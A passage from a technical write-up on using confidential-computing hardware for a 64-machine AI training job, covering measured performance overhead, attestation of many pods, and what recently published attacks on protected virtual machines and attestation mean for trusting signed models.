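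The other rows come from *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, a company that runs all its models in protected hardware. They also compared protected and unprotected runs of the same setup, running each mode once and taking the median speed after a warm-up, typically over 80 to 100 steps. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they come from single runs, but LoRA lost a larger share of its speed than full fine-tuning on both machines. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, so each step involves less computation and the fixed overhead takes up more of the total time.

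The two groups disagree about what causes the training overhead. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypted communication between GPUs. Verma and Drean found that small exchanges took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper, even though Hopper doesn't encrypt those links. They conclude that the delay comes from setting up each exchange, not from encryption. Their comparison is hard to reconcile with encryption as the main cause, at least for small messages.

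All seven results are for a single machine. NVIDIA's claim of up to 98% of normal performance is for inference, so it is weak evidence for a training job like this one. The slower links between 64 machines could push the overhead for the 21-day job well above the figures in the table, and none of these sources measured it.

### Attesting 64 pods

Processors sign a separate report for each virtual machine, so the 21-day job would produce 64 CPU reports and evidence from 512 GPUs, with no single hardware signature covering them all.

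Contrast comes closest to treating the job as a unit. One manifest can list the permitted initdata for every pod, and the Coordinator checks each pod against it before issuing a certificate. Workers can then refuse to train with any pod that lacks a certificate, as they could with SVIDs. A replacement pod on day 15 goes through the same check.

But the manifest only lists what may run, so if the researcher submits the same specification twice, pods from both runs qualify. To distinguish the runs, the platform could have worker 0 create a random run number at the start and have every worker include it in its next hardware report. Worker 0 would add these reports to the signed model directory, along with new reports from any replacement pods. A verifier could then count 64 workers with the same h and run number. This is a proposal, and the workers' code would have to enforce it.

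With rack-scale hardware, a verifier might have eight systems to check instead of 64, because 512 GPUs would fill seven Vera Rubin racks and part of an eighth. In a conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA covered attestation of a whole rack and a solution for confidential computing across several nodes. They also listed as unsolved the problem of binding separate components together so that an attacker can't substitute one or relay another's evidence. For now, software has to combine separate pieces of evidence for a job of this size.

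### What published attacks imply

Researchers disclosed attacks on protected virtual machines on both AMD and Intel processors in September 2026. *Mior* (2026) attacks AMD's SEV-SNP using only software. It lets someone who controls the host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses a small, cheap device attached to a server's memory to interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD systems. On Intel TDX, it can also forge attestation reports.

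These attacks suit the people attestation is supposed to guard against, since a node's administrator controls the host and can often open the server. NVIDIA doesn't claim to stop every such attack, and Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of its GPU protection. Hardware evidence is therefore more convincing when the verifier is worried about a remote intruder or a dishonest tenant than about the organisation that owns the machines. Locks, cameras and outside inspectors still matter when the concern is the owner.

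Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine after the client has checked a genuine one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Contrast is among the affected products. A worker in a training job could send data or a secret to the wrong machine, so its signing credentials need their own protection.

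A newly published attack also makes older hardware reports less trustworthy. A model signed in March 2026 may have a report from a processor that somebody could already have broken, and the report would look the same whether or not they had. The platform should record the firmware version with each signature so that verifiers can later find the models that a newly published attack affects. Google's tokens help by including the date of the platform's security level, though Google Cloud doesn't guarantee that its machines keep up with Intel's latest reference values.

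Organisations can also require both a hardware report and provenance from `job-signer` for the same model. An attacker who forged the report would then have to compromise the control plane too, unless they are an administrator who already runs both the hardware and the control plane.
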